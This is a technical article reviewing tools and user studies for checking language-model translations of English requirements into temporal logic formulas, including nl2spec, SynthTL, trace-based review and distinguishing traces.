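| Fragment | Part of the formula |
|---|---|
| do not enter the kitchen | ¬k |
| the floor is dry | d |
| … until … | … U … |

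The last pair is the shortest, and it contains the only difference between A and the weaker candidate B. Splitting the formula shows the reviewer which part is difficult, but the reviewer still has to know what U requires.

### How nl2spec makes and uses the pairs

The standard nl2spec prompt lists the temporal operators with their English names and gives two worked examples. Each example has a sentence, a slot for user-supplied translations, an explanation, a dictionary of pairs and a final formula. The model follows the same pattern for a new sentence, so it writes the pairs before the formula.

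The tool can send the same prompt several times. It counts how many runs produced each pair, shows the result as a confidence score, and offers the alternatives in a drop-down menu. The pairs the user chooses or edits then fill the slot in the next prompt.

The confidence score measures agreement between runs, which is weaker evidence of correctness than the word "confidence" suggests. Cosler and colleagues tested it with three runs at a setting that makes a model's answers vary little, so a mistake that a model makes consistently, as GPT-5.2 often did in the *SCP-NL2TL* study, would get the highest possible score. By default, nl2spec also passes the highest-scoring version of each pair to the next round, so a mistake that the user overlooks can carry the same weight there as a correction.

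The formula in a pair can be incomplete. For "whenever a holds, b holds as well", the tool wrote G(a ∧ b), which requires both a and b at every step. Changing the formula paired with "b holds as well" to "→ b" fixed the error. An arrow with nothing on its left is neither true nor false on a trace, so nobody can check that pair by itself, but it works as a hint to the model.

Listing each phrase beside its part of the formula makes a mistranslated word easier to spot. In a sample prompt for smart homes, Cosler and colleagues translate the "only ... if" in "Lights are only on if somebody is in the room" as ↔, which means "exactly when". The formula therefore requires the lights to be on whenever somebody is in the room, even if that person is asleep. A reader could easily miss this in a long formula. It is harder to miss in a two-column list, at least for someone who knows that ↔ works in both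 directions.

### What the test on 36 sentences measured

With Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022, nl2spec correctly translated 16 of the experts' 36 sentences (44.4%) at the first attempt, a figure that is now out of date. Editing raised the total to 31 (86.1%). The 15 repaired translations needed 1.86 rounds of editing on average and at most three.

The study's five experts only supplied difficult sentences and the formulas they had in mind. Cosler and colleagues call this an expert user study and conclude that people can use nl2spec efficiently, but they describe no group of reviewers using the tool and report neither how long people took nor how many errors they missed. The researchers describe the edits as their own, and they counted a formula as correct when it matched what the expert meant. Someone who knows the right answer can see which pair to change and when to stop, but a reviewer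 may not know either. The 86.1% therefore shows that edits can steer the model to the right formula, but not that reviewers would find those edits.

Editing also worked much better with Codex, where it repaired 15 of 20 failures, than with GPT-3.5 Turbo, where it repaired 9 of 24 and raised the number of correct sentences from 12 to 21. Newer models probably follow the pairs more closely.

Editing a single pair fixed the tool's translation of "Whenever a holds, b must hold in the next two steps". The tool had written G(a → X X b), which requires b exactly two steps later. The expert meant G(a → (b ∨ X b)), in which the current step counts as one of the two. Other people might want b at one of the two steps after the current one, or at both. The pair helps by putting the whole question on one short line, but the reviewer still has to think of the readings that the model didn't offer.

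Another repair was probably unnecessary. For "a holds until b holds or always a holds", the tool wrote a U (b ∨ G a), and an edit with explicit brackets turned this into the expert's (a U b) ∨ G a. These are the two equivalent forms of the weak until discussed earlier, so the edit changed only the notation. If the first version was counted as a failure, the 15 repairs include one that corrected no error.

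At least one of the five remaining failures may not be the tool's fault either. For "a releases b", Cosler and colleagues list the expected formula as (b U (b ∧ ¬a)) ∨ G b, which allows b to stop after a step at which a is off. The standard release operator requires b to continue through the first step at which a is on. A user who edited the pairs towards the standard meaning would not have reached the expected answer.

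### Correct parts can make a wrong whole

The first worked example in nl2spec's standard prompt translates "Globally if a holds then c is true until b" in four parts. The condition becomes a, what must follow becomes c U b, the two joined become a → c U b, and "Globally" becomes G. All four translations are right, but the final formula is printed without brackets, as "G a -> c U b". By the usual convention G applies only to the a, so the formula means (G a) → (c U b) instead of the intended G(a → (c U b)). On the trace {}, {a}, {}, …, a holds at the second step and c and b never hold. The intended formula forbids this trace, but the printed one allows it because it requires nothing unless a holds at every step. The prompt's second example, "G r -> F g" for requests and grants, has the same problem.

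It is unclear whether nl2spec ever misreads a formula this way. The parser that Cosler and colleagues cite is WhiteMech's *LTLf2DFA*, a tool for finite-trace logic. Its README gives no rule of precedence, though its sample formula, G(a -> X b), has brackets. The prompt that the model receives may also have brackets that were lost in printing, since another prompt in the longer version of the nl2spec paper shows the absolute value of a signal as "absx[t]". The example does show that the same four correct pairs fit two very different formulas, so a reviewer who checks only the pairs can't tell which one the tool has built.

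Tools disagree about how to read unbracketed formulas. According to Spot's *Common input and output options for LTL/PSL formulas*, Spot reads a U b U c as a U (b U c), while the model checker Spin reads it as (a U b) U c. The trace {a}, {c}, {}, … satisfies the first and violates the second. In LSV's *LTL 2 BA*, a translator from LTL to automata, the Boolean operators have no priority and users are told to write brackets. A review tool should show its readers fully bracketed formulas, which Spot has an option to print.

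Even with clear notation, a language model may combine good parts into a wrong formula. Cosler and colleagues took 11 sentences that Codex had translated correctly and Bloom, a weaker open-source model, had not. They gave Bloom the pairs that Codex had generated, each matching a phrase in the sentence to a piece of the formula. Bloom then translated 4 of the 11 sentences correctly and still failed on the other seven.

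### Letting software assemble the formula

Mendoza, Hahn and Trippel, who had worked on nl2spec, later built SynthTL, a tool that does this last step without the model. It arranges the sub-translations in a tree (*Translating Natural Language to Temporal Logics with Large Language Models*, 2024).

The model first replaces fragments of the sentence with symbols and translates the shortened sentence that remains. Each fragment then becomes a branch of the tree and goes through the same process, until the model finds nothing more to split. The sentence from the nl2spec prompt could produce this tree:

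| Node | English | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Globally P | G P |
| P | if Q then R | Q → R |
| Q | a holds | a |
| R | c is true until b | c U b |

Ordinary software then replaces each symbol with the formula from its row, which gives G(a → (c U b)). P stands for the whole conditional, so the G at the root has to apply to all of it. The software must insert each piece as a unit, with brackets or in a syntax tree, because pasting the text of P after the G would repeat the earlier mistake. No language model writes the final formula, so none can drop or move a piece at this stage.

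At each node, the model proposes several ways to split the text and several formulas. SynthTL discards any formula that is malformed, always true or always false, or missing one of the symbols introduced by the split. The last rule prevents a branch from being dropped unnoticed. The human then accepts or rejects each remaining proposal and supplies a correct one if all of them are wrong.

The tree also keeps the number of judgements manageable. If each of ten nodes has two plausible formulas, there are 1,024 possible complete formulas, but the human judges only 20 short ones.

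### The bus protocol test

Mendoza and colleagues tested SynthTL on three components of Arm's AMBA AHB protocol, a set of rules for how parts of a chip exchange data. The components had descriptions of 268 to 643 words and formulas of 351 to 490 symbols. By comparison, the longest sentence in the nl2spec test had 21 words.

When GPT-3.5 was used on the controller component, the human made 96 inspections. The paper's summary calls these sub-translations, but the detailed results count both formulas and ways of splitting the text. The human supplied 18 formulas and 11 splits because none of the proposed ones was acceptable. The 18 formulas averaged roughly 14 symbols, about 3% of the length of the full formula. The final tree had 56 nodes. Using GPT-4 saved little work, as the human still made 92 inspections and corrected 17 formulas and 12 splits.

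For comparison, the researchers gave an idealised version of nl2spec the correct parts and had the model put them together. The model had three tries in each round and received larger correct pieces after each failed round. It did not produce the right formula in any of the six runs, covering three components and two models. Current models would very likely do better, but a reviewer would still have to read the assembled formula to check whether it was right.

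The paper calls the "human" in this test an oracle and describes no participants. Other researchers had already formalised the protocol by hand, and their formula served as the standard of correctness. The oracle always chose a correct option or supplied one, so the final formula was guaranteed to be correct. The test measured how many pieces and symbols there were to check. It didn't measure how long a person would take or how many mistakes a person would miss.

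Checking the controller piece by piece means reading about one and a half times as many symbols as the full formula contains. Most pieces are short, but the longest has about 96 symbols. That is roughly twice the length of the longest specification in the capture-the-flag experiment by Siu and colleagues, where people already struggled.

A real reviewer would also make mistakes when writing corrections. The researchers surveyed by Greenman and colleagues in 2022 got 28% of their written formulas wrong, and at that rate about 5 of the 18 corrections would be wrong. The survey questions were deliberately tricky, so the true number could well be lower, but one wrong piece is usually enough to make the whole formula wrong. The reviewer could also miss faulty nodes. If they recognise each one with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, the chance of recognising all 18 is 40%. Raising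 that chance to 90% would require 99.4% accuracy on each node.

Neither the indented English in the capture-the-flag experiment nor the step-by-step query explanations tested by Ning and colleagues helped people much, which gives little reason for optimism about SynthTL. But neither format let people edit a temporal formula piece by piece, so SynthTL might still do better.

### Pieces whose meaning depends on their neighbours

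A piece of a formula can look right on its own but be wrong in its place in the full formula, so Mendoza and colleagues go too far when they argue that the human never has to read the whole formula.

Approving each piece of a formula does not guarantee that the whole is right. One example is "The green light stays on until it goes off for good", with g for the light being on. A natural split has "P until Q" at the root, translated as P U Q. The fragment "the green light stays on" becomes G g, and "it goes off for good" becomes G ¬g. A reviewer could approve all three, and the software would combine them as approved into (G g) U (G ¬g), the formula with an added G from the catalogue of errors. If the light is on at the first step, G g requires it to stay on forever, so G ¬g can never come true. The formula is therefore satisfied only by runs in which the light never comes on.

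The main example in the nl2spec paper has a subtler problem of this kind. The tool translates the requirement that, globally, two grants do not hold at the same time until it is allowed as G(¬(g₀ ∧ g₁) U a). Cosler and colleagues describe this translation as correct and point to the pair for "do not hold at the same time" as a help in checking it. That pair is right, but the outer G restarts the until at every step, and each time U requires permission to arrive. The formula therefore requires permission again and again, forever, which few readers would take from the English. A tree would produce the same formula from the same pieces.

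Some fragments have no fixed translation. Mendoza and colleagues note that "signal READY holds" could mean that READY is true now, at the next step or always, or that it keeps its current value at the next step. The text that shows which meaning is intended may be in a different paragraph, so SynthTL searches the document for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. A reviewer needs to see those passages too. Showing each piece inside its parent formula would also help, so that the reviewer sees (G g) U Q and not just G g.

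Other sentences are hard to split. In SynthTL, each symbol has to replace an unbroken stretch of text, and no stretch may lie inside another. "The robot and the lift never move at the same time" contains no unbroken stretch that means "the robot moves". A model could leave such a sentence as one node, and the reviewer would then have to read the whole formula. Mendoza and colleagues found no specification that could not be split at all, but they used only three, from a protocol text that its writers had prepared with formalisation in mind. Ordinary instructions may be harder to split.

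Some sentences, such as "a and b or c", can also be split in more than one reasonable way. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps several grammatical analyses of a sentence and turns them into candidate STL formulas, so the software doesn't choose a grouping before anyone has seen it. With ARTEMIS, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) have moved from inspecting pieces to accepting or rejecting whole traces.

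### What the model checker can point to

After the human approves the tree, SynthTL checks the complete formula against the chip design. If the design violates the formula, the tool rewrites the formula as conditions joined by "and" and finds the ones that fail. It then flags the nodes that contributed to those conditions.

To test this, Mendoza and colleagues added a G, an X or a ¬ to a random node of a correct tree. The broad version of the method flags every node that contributed to a failed condition. It always flagged the faulty node, but it flagged about 63% of all nodes, according to the paper's table of results (the text says 56.8%). A stricter version flags a node only if every condition it contributed to fails. It flagged 38.5% of nodes and still included the faulty one 97.1% of the time. In a tree of 56 nodes, the reviewer would have to reread about 22 instead of all of them.

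However, the test included only mistakes that made the design fail the check. A mistake that makes the formula too weak, such as the familiar missing outer G, lets a correct design pass, so the tool flags nothing. When the researchers tested for faulty translations, they also used the correct formula in place of a chip design. That design matched the intention perfectly, whereas real designs have faults of their own.

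Those faults can even affect which formula SynthTL returns. If the human accepts several readings of a fragment, SynthTL searches for a combination that the design satisfies and by default returns the strictest. Suppose a reviewer accepts both B and D for the kitchen sentence. The controller from the earlier example, which stops checking the floor once it is first dry, satisfies only B, so the search returns B. If the speaker meant D, the controller has a bug that B doesn't catch. The reviewer should choose between the readings before the tool checks them against the design.

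### Checking again after an edit

An edit in nl2spec goes back through the language model, which may not apply it or may change something the reviewer had already approved. Such changes can be helpful. When Cosler and colleagues edited the translation of "process 0 terminates" to t_p0, the model also changed the translation of "process 1 will start" to s_p1, in the same style. But an edit to one pair can also make another pair wrong, so after each round the reviewer should reread every pair that differs from the previous version, and then the whole formula.

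When a human edits one node, SynthTL limits the damage by using software to leave the other nodes unchanged. If the human changes the node's English or how it splits, the tool generates new pieces for that node and asks for approval again. If the human changes only a formula, the tool runs the model checker directly.

That shortcut is risky. Suppose the tree for the green light originally had g for "the green light stays on", which is correct inside the until. A reviewer who looks at that node alone may decide that "stays" needs a G and change g to G g. The edit changes what the parent means, but nobody has to look at the parent again. The model checker would catch this particular mistake, since any design that ever turns the light on would fail, but it would miss an edit that made the formula too weak.

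Comparing the formula before and after the edit is an easy extra check. Spot's command-line tool ltlfilt can test whether two formulas are equivalent, and Duret-Lutz (2019), one of Spot's developers, explains how to find the formulas in a file that are equivalent to a given one. If the old and new versions are equivalent, the edit changed only the notation, as with the brackets in the nl2spec example.

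If the old and new formulas aren't equivalent, software can test whether the new one is stricter by searching for a run that satisfies it and violates the old one. Adding the missing G to r → F b should make the formula stricter, so no such run should exist. If the search finds one, the edit has also loosened something. Changing candidate A to candidate B should loosen the formula, because B is weaker. The reviewer only needs to know whether the edit was supposed to add or remove a restriction.

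None of these comparisons detects a change in what a proposition stands for. If someone redefines k from "the robot is in the kitchen" to "the robot is entering the kitchen", the formula keeps the same symbols and the software reports no difference. The reviewer then has to reread every node that contains k.

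## Do example traces help a reviewer judge a formula?

A reviewer can approve every piece of a formula and still miss a fault in the whole. An example trace avoids this problem because it shows a run that the complete formula allows or forbids. The software has already worked out whether the formula allows the run, so the reviewer only has to decide whether the run is acceptable, without reading any logic. How much the reviewer learns depends on which run the software picks.

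### How a tool finds a trace

Tools usually first turn the formula into a Büchi automaton, a diagram of states joined by arrows, with a condition on each arrow. A run follows one arrow per step, and the automaton accepts any run that passes through an accepting state infinitely often. Two states are enough for candidate C, G(k → F d), where k means the robot is in the kitchen and d means the floor is dry.

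| Current state | Condition at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Settled (start, accepting) | ¬k ∨ d | Settled |
| Settled | k ∧ ¬d | Waiting |
| Waiting | ¬d | Waiting |
| Waiting | d | Settled |

The automaton moves to Waiting when the robot is in the kitchen on a wet floor, and back to Settled when the floor dries. It rejects any run that stays in Waiting forever.

To find a satisfying trace, the software looks for a path from the start to an accepting state and a loop from that state back to itself. It can then print the infinite trace as a few opening steps followed by a repeating part. For C, the loop from Settled to itself is enough. The loop's condition holds when both propositions are false, so the simplest satisfying trace is {}, {}, …, in which the robot never enters the kitchen and the floor never dries.

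To produce a violating trace, the software does the same with the negated formula. The negation of C is equivalent to F(k ∧ G ¬d). Its simplest trace is {k}, {}, {}, …, in which the robot is in the kitchen at the first step and the floor stays wet forever.

Reviewers can get example traces from free software. Duret-Lutz's *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot* describes a web page that compares two formulas and returns traces that satisfy one but not the other. Comparing a formula with "true" therefore produces a trace that violates the formula.

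### Why the simplest trace may reveal nothing

The next table gives the simplest traces for the four candidate translations of "Do not enter the kitchen until the floor is dry". "Simplest" means that as few propositions as possible are true, as early as possible.

| Candidate | Simplest run allowed | Simplest run forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| A: ¬k U d | {d}, {}, {}, … | {}, {}, {}, … |
| B: (¬k U d) ∨ G¬k | {}, {}, {}, … | {k}, {}, {}, … |
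| C: G(k → F d) | {}, {}, {}, … | {k}, {}, {}, … |
| D: G(¬d → ¬k) | {}, {}, {}, … | {k}, {}, {}, … |

These traces work well for A, because a reviewer would probably object to forbidding a robot that waits forever outside a wet kitchen.

Example traces don't help a reviewer find the problem with C. In the allowed run, the robot never goes near the kitchen, which is acceptable under any reading of the instruction. In the forbidden run, it stands on a floor that never dries, and most reviewers would agree that it shouldn't. They would then approve C, even though both runs fit B and D equally well. A very careful reviewer might notice that the robot in the forbidden run starts in the kitchen and never enters it. That would expose the problem with k, which back-translation tends to hide, but not the problem with C.

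Software that has several candidate formulas can search for runs that satisfy some of them and violate others, as the learner in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) does. If it has only one formula, it needs another rule for choosing runs.

One rule is to pick runs that exercise every part of the formula. Software testers have a similar aim when they derive tests from requirements, and *A Formal Analysis of Requirements-Based Testing*, by Pecheur, Raimondi and Brat, formalizes how to do this for LTL. But a tool can follow such a rule and still produce an unhelpful run. If the rule only requires the robot to be in the kitchen at some step, the run {k, d}, {k, d}, … satisfies it, but the floor is dry at every step, so the run reveals nothing wrong with C.

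Under a stricter rule, the software must find a run whose verdict would change if an operator were removed. Removing F from candidate C gives G(k → d), so the run must satisfy C but violate G(k → d). The simplest such run is {k}, {d}, {}, …, in which the robot is in the kitchen while the floor is wet and the floor dries one step later. Anyone who wrote the original instruction would reject that run and therefore reject C.

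Another rule is to pick runs close to violation, so that changing a single fact changes the verdict. This rule isn't enough on its own, since even {}, {}, … becomes a forbidden run of C when k is added at the first step. The two rules work better together. The allowed run {k}, {d}, {}, … and the forbidden run {k}, {}, {}, … differ only in whether the floor dries at the second step. Comparing them shows that C lets the robot onto a wet floor as long as the floor dries afterwards.

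A reviewer needs to see both allowed and forbidden runs, because a tool that showed only allowed runs would never reveal what is wrong with A.

### Measuring the margin in STL

For STL, software can measure how close a signal is to violating a formula by computing its robustness, the margin by which the signal satisfies the formula (positive) or violates it (negative). For the condition v < 30, the robustness at any moment is 30 − v. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" reverses the sign. G takes the lowest value in its time interval, and F takes the highest.

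Suppose a vehicle must keep its speed v below 30 for four seconds, written G[0,4](v < 30), and the software has one reading per second.

| Speeds at seconds 0 to 4 | Margins | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 |
| 20, 24, 28, 29, 26 | 10, 6, 2, 1, 4 | 1 |
| 20, 24, 28, 31, 26 | 10, 6, 2, −1, 4 | −1 |

The signal with a robustness of 1 is more useful to a reviewer than the one with 20. If the limit should have been 25, the reviewer can spot the error from seeing the formula accept a speed of 29, but not from seeing it accept a steady 10, which is within both limits.

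Traces with low robustness are less useful for exposing wrong time intervals. In the catalogue of errors, the trace that exposes a speed limit ending at second 10 instead of second 15 has a robustness of 10, because the vehicle keeps to 20 while the formula applies and speeds up only after second 10. A tool that looked for the smallest margin would raise the speed to almost 30 between seconds 5 and 10, but its search would not constrain the speed after that.

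The robustness margin also depends on how the formula is written. For example, "the car ahead is less than 50 metres away" can be written as gap > 0 ∧ gap < 50. The margin is then 25 at 25 metres but only 2 at 2 metres, so the more dangerous situation gets the lower score. In *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024) found a problem of this kind in their own formula for dangerous driving, and they suggest an equivalent formula that uses the reciprocals of distances and gives more sensible margins.

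### Three ways of showing runs

FRET, NASA's tool for writing requirements in structured English, includes a simulator, which Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues describe in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET*. The simulator draws each variable as a line that steps up and down over time. When the user changes a line, the simulator recalculates whether the requirement holds at each point. To do this, it turns the drawn trace into a small state machine and runs the model checker NuSMV on it.

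This quickly settles a doubt about a particular run, but the user has to think of the run. Someone who believes that C keeps the robot off wet floors may never try a run that would prove them wrong.

STL Debugger, which Reimann and colleagues used in their work on driving scenarios, can also generate a signal that satisfies a given formula. If the user supplies a signal as well, it calculates the formula's truth value and robustness on that signal. One of their early formulas for "danger" was too loose, and the tool soon generated a signal in which the two vehicles were too far apart to endanger each other. They then redefined danger in terms of a recognised safe distance between vehicles. They found the tool useful even though they already knew logic, but they report only their own experience and didn't measure anything.

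It probably helped that their formulas describe events. They point out that formal traffic rules mostly use "always", while descriptions of dangerous scenarios mostly use "eventually" and "until". A signal satisfies a description of danger only if something happens that counts as danger, so even an arbitrary example shows what the formula covers. But a run in which k never happens satisfies a rule such as "whenever k, then d". The same tool could therefore produce a useful example for a cut-in by another car and an uninformative one, such as an idle robot, for the kitchen rule.

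A timeline drawing avoids the choice by showing every satisfying run at once. In *What's in a Name?*, Li, Gurushankar and colleagues built ltl2timeline, a tool that converts a formula into a Büchi automaton and then into a regular expression, a compact notation for patterns of steps. The tool then simplifies the expression and draws it. Each node is one time step and carries a condition on the propositions. An egg-shaped node may repeat any finite number of times, including zero, a grey box repeats forever, and parallel lines are alternatives.

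For C, the drawing should be a grey box with two parallel lines. One line is a single step with the condition ¬k ∨ d. The other has a step with k ∧ ¬d, then any number of steps with ¬d, and finally a step with d. The simplest traces leave out the behaviour shown by this second line. The reviewer still has to read the conditions and realise that k ∧ ¬d means a robot on a wet floor.

A timeline could also make a missing outer G easier to see. In Newcomb and Ochoa's example of ltl2timeline, GPT 5.2's formula appears as (f ∨ ¬a) → X e. It has no outer G, so its timeline should constrain only the first two steps. Newcomb and Ochoa had judged all 30 formulas for the same requirement correct. If the requirement was meant to apply throughout a run, and the formula appears as the model wrote it, the timeline shows a mistake that their manual check missed.

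Li and colleagues prove that their conversion preserves the formula's meaning. Their tool could draw 85 of the 91 formulas they tested from real projects. The other six took too long or were too complicated to draw. For formulas that describe a binary counter, the length of the timeline grew roughly exponentially with the number of bits, and the tool ran out of time beyond six bits.

They conclude that the tool provides helpful visualisations, but they measured only the size of the drawings and whether the tool finished in time. They have not yet tested the drawings on people and call for a survey of engineers. *Linear Temporal Logic and Timeline Visualization* works towards such a survey, which would inform the design of a tool that lets users change a formula by editing its timeline. Li and colleagues also argue that sets of satisfying and violating traces are not enough to understand a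 formula. They may be right, since a few traces can't cover every run, but they offer no evidence that people do better with timelines.

### When people make their own traces

Hurley and colleagues tested whether people judge STL specifications better when they have to construct examples first. Their experiment is the best evidence on traces and human judgement.

The experiment used a variant of the capture-the-flag game from the study by Siu and colleagues. Blue won by reaching a goal within 30 steps without coming within one space of a red opponent. Participants judged whether each of ten specifications was valid, meaning that blue would win on every trajectory that satisfied it. The specifications used only F and G and had 43 to 97 symbols, longer than those in the earlier study. Participants received $15 plus $2 for each correct answer.

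Of the 55 adults who completed the experiment, most came from a pool of volunteers from the general public. They worked under one of three conditions:

- **No trajectories.** Participants judged each specification directly, though they had scratch paper.
- **Unchecked trajectories.** To answer "valid", participants first had to draw three trajectories that satisfied the specification and won. To answer "invalid", they had to draw one that satisfied the specification and lost. Nothing told them whether their trajectories really satisfied it.
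- **Checked trajectories.** The task was the same, but a monitor rejected any trajectory that broke the specification. After three failures in a row, participants could give up and guess.

| Condition | Participants | Gave up on the task | Accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trajectories | 17 | 4 | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Unchecked trajectories | 18 | 3 | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Checked trajectories | 16 | 1 | 67% | 40 minutes |

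The accuracy and time figures exclude the people who gave up. The table also omits four participants who drew unchecked trajectories while thinking aloud. The researchers analysed those four separately.

All three groups did better than chance, but the differences in accuracy between them were not significant. Drawing trajectories roughly doubled the time people spent. No group was significantly more confident when right than when wrong.

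The experiment was too small to show that drawing trajectories doesn't help. Based on the published averages and spreads, the effect of checked trajectories could plausibly range from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 16. The scoring also put that group at a slight disadvantage, because any guess made after giving up on a question counted as wrong, even if it was right. Eight of the 160 answers were such guesses. Still, the most likely gain is small for a method that took twice as long, and Hurley and colleagues consider accuracy of 60 to 70% unacceptable for most real uses.

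The overall accuracy of 65% can't be compared directly with the 45% in the study by Siu and colleagues. Participants here had two possible answers instead of three, so guessing would give 50% instead of 33%. If people either knew the answer or guessed evenly among the options, they knew it about 30% of the time here and about 18% of the time in the earlier study. The rules of the game were also different, and the 65% excludes people who gave up.

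### Why correct trajectories went with wrong answers

In the unchecked condition, 34% of the trajectories broke the specification. Some missed a time limit by one step, some ignored a whole part of the specification, and some were too short to be meaningful. In the checked condition, the monitor rejected 108 of 506 trajectories (21%). Many people were therefore unsure what the specification allowed, even when looking at a specific path on a map.

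People who answered correctly were more likely to have drawn trajectories that satisfied the specification when it was valid, but less likely when it was invalid.

The rules of the task probably explain this. Someone who wrongly called an invalid specification "valid" had to draw three winning trajectories that satisfied it, which is usually easy because a specification that allows some losing trajectories may also allow plenty of winning ones. Someone who rightly called it "invalid" had to find a losing trajectory that still satisfied every part of the specification, which is much harder. A person could correctly suspect that the specification was invalid but draw a losing trajectory that it forbade.

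The same thing could easily happen with the kitchen instruction. A reviewer who wants to test C might imagine a robot that waits for the floor to dry and then goes in, one that goes in much later and one that never goes in. All three runs are acceptable and satisfy C, so C seems correct. The run that exposes the problem with C has a robot on a wet floor, but a reviewer who has misread C believes it forbids such runs. Drawing more examples of what the formula is supposed to mean won't correct that belief. Hurley and colleagues similarly suggest that making trajectories may draw people's attention to only part of what a specification allows.

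One participant had a better strategy, which was to imagine the robot trying to get caught and ask whether the specification would stop it. A reviewer could do the same with C by imagining a robot trying to walk on wet floors.

Checking the trajectories seemed to make the work less unpleasant. Of the fourteen people who said they found the task confusing or frustrating, eight had drawn unchecked trajectories, five had drawn none, and one had drawn checked ones. This modestly supports giving immediate feedback in a tool like FRET's simulator, even if accuracy doesn't improve much.

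### Being shown well-chosen examples

Making a trace is a different task from being shown one. In the experiment by Hurley and colleagues, people had to work out for themselves what the specification allowed, and they often failed at this step. If software supplies the traces, it does this step correctly every time, and it can pick traces that the reviewer would not have thought of.

Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could generate a varied set of trajectories that only just satisfy an STL specification and show these to people as edge cases. They didn't test the idea, and nobody appears to have since shown reviewers well-chosen traces of a temporal formula and counted the errors they catch. The closest evidence comes from Alloy, a tool that takes a set of logical rules and produces small example structures that obey them.

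Dyer, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output*, had online participants work out hidden rules from examples. One set of rules described a spaceship's route past a series of stations, and included a rule that the ship could not skip more than two stations in a row. Some participants saw only examples that obeyed the rules, either one or several at a time. Others saw both examples that obeyed the rules and examples that broke them, or only examples that broke them. Participants then had to tell valid examples from invalid ones and true rules from false ones.

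Showing several valid examples at once made no clear difference. Invalid examples helped somewhat with each of the three sets of rules, though the best way to present them varied. When students thought aloud during a similar task, they guessed which rule an invalid example broke, then checked that no valid example broke the same rule. With a larger set of rules they often guessed wrong, but carefully chosen pairs of valid and invalid examples helped them decide what to test.

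This supports showing a reviewer pairs of runs such as {k}, {d}, {}, … and {k}, {}, {}, …. But the participants had to discover rules they didn't know, whereas a reviewer already knows what they intend and only has to notice when a run conflicts with it. That should be easier, provided the reviewer has thought about the situation the run shows.

Examples chosen by a neat mathematical principle don't necessarily help. In *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*, by Danas, Nelson and colleagues, students had written a scheme for freeing unused computer memory. The scheme failed when memory cells referred to one another in a circle, and the students had to write a rule banning all such circles. One group saw only the smallest possible counterexamples and another only the largest.

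Many students, including 28 of the 35 who had been given the smallest examples, found this so frustrating that they switched back to Alloy's ordinary ones. Of the seven who kept using the smallest examples, three wrote a correct rule and three banned only cells that referred to themselves. Only two of the 15 students who kept using the largest examples wrote a correct rule. Because so many students switched, the study can't show which kind of example is better.

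The mistake with the smallest examples is still understandable, because a cell that refers to itself is the smallest possible circle and gave those students little reason to think about larger ones. A reviewer who sees only {k}, {}, {}, … as a forbidden run of C could likewise conclude that C bans the robot from every wet floor, when it bans the robot only from floors that never dry.

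## How many traces does it take to choose among candidate formulas?

With two candidate formulas, φ₁ and φ₂, software can look for a run on which they disagree. This is a distinguishing trace, and it satisfies

(φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂) ∨ (¬φ₁ ∧ φ₂).

A model checker either finds such a trace or shows that the two formulas are equivalent, in which case the reviewer has nothing to decide. If a trace exists, the reviewer says whether it is acceptable, and either answer eliminates one candidate. Only one half of the formula can be true when one candidate is stricter than the other. In the kitchen example, D is stricter than B, so B allows and D forbids every trace that separates them.

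### Two answers for four candidates

Three short traces are enough to distinguish the four candidate translations of "Do not enter the kitchen until the floor is dry". The last four columns show whether each candidate allows the trace.

| Trace | What happens | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t₁: {}, {}, {}, … | The floor never dries and the robot never goes in. | no | yes | yes | yes |
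| t₂: {k}, {d}, {}, … | The robot is in the kitchen on a wet floor, which dries one step later. | no | no | yes | no |
| t₃: {d}, {k}, {}, … | The floor is dry, then gets wet again, and the robot is in the kitchen. | yes | yes | no | no |

The best trace to start with is t₃. If the reviewer accepts it, only A and B remain, and t₁ distinguishes them. If the reviewer rejects it, C and D remain, and t₂ distinguishes them. Either way, two answers are enough. A tool that starts with t₁ may need only one answer, because rejecting t₁ leaves only A. But accepting t₁ leaves three candidates, which can take two more answers to tell apart.

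Choosing among n candidate formulas that all differ in meaning takes at least log₂ n yes-or-no answers, rounded up, in the worst case, because each answer can only split the candidates into two groups. That is 2 answers for 4 candidates and 10 for 1,000.

### Comparing two candidates at a time

*Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language* (Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar, 2020) presents LTLTalk, a tool that asks the user about traces that distinguish candidate formulas. The user gives commands to a simulated robot that moves over wet and dry tiles and picks up coloured shapes. When LTLTalk can't interpret a command, the user steers the robot through one example. The tool then searches for small formulas that fit the example and match the words of the command.

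One example fits far too many formulas, so the tool assumes that the user stopped as soon as the task was complete and didn't pick up more than necessary. It therefore treats any shortened version of the example as a failure to do the task.

For the command "take one red item from (7,4)", LTLTalk had four candidates:

- take one red item;
- take one item of any colour;
- take every red item;
- cross a wet tile and then take every red item.

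It first showed the robot picking up a green triangle. The user rejected this, which eliminated the second candidate. It then showed the robot staying dry and taking one of two red items. The user accepted this, which eliminated the last two.

Here two answers eliminated three rivals, but LTLTalk isn't designed to eliminate several candidates with one answer. It picks a trace that separates its two highest-ranked candidates, and the answer may eliminate only one candidate. With n candidates, the user may therefore have to answer n − 1 questions. To make each question easier, LTLTalk looks for a short run in a nearly empty world. The run has to obey the world's rules, so the robot never walks through a wall.

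Gavran and colleagues tested the tool on ten commands of their own, running each five times with five candidates. A run took an average of 2.4 questions and 9.6 seconds of waiting. The tool found the right formula in 38 of the 50 runs, although it had ranked that formula first in only 15. The right formula was among the five candidates in 38 runs, so the questions apparently led to it whenever it was a candidate.

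The paper describes no participants, so this is a test of the algorithm. Gavran (2022) repeats the ten-command test in *Planning and Specification Problems for Multi-Robot Systems, Powered by Formal Methods*. LTLTalk's predecessor, Flipper, did have a user study. In *Precise but Natural Specification for Robot Tasks* (2018), 31 people with programming experience worked through 21 tasks. That study tested whether people would define and reuse their own phrases for commands, and didn't involve distinguishing traces.

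### Splitting the candidates in half

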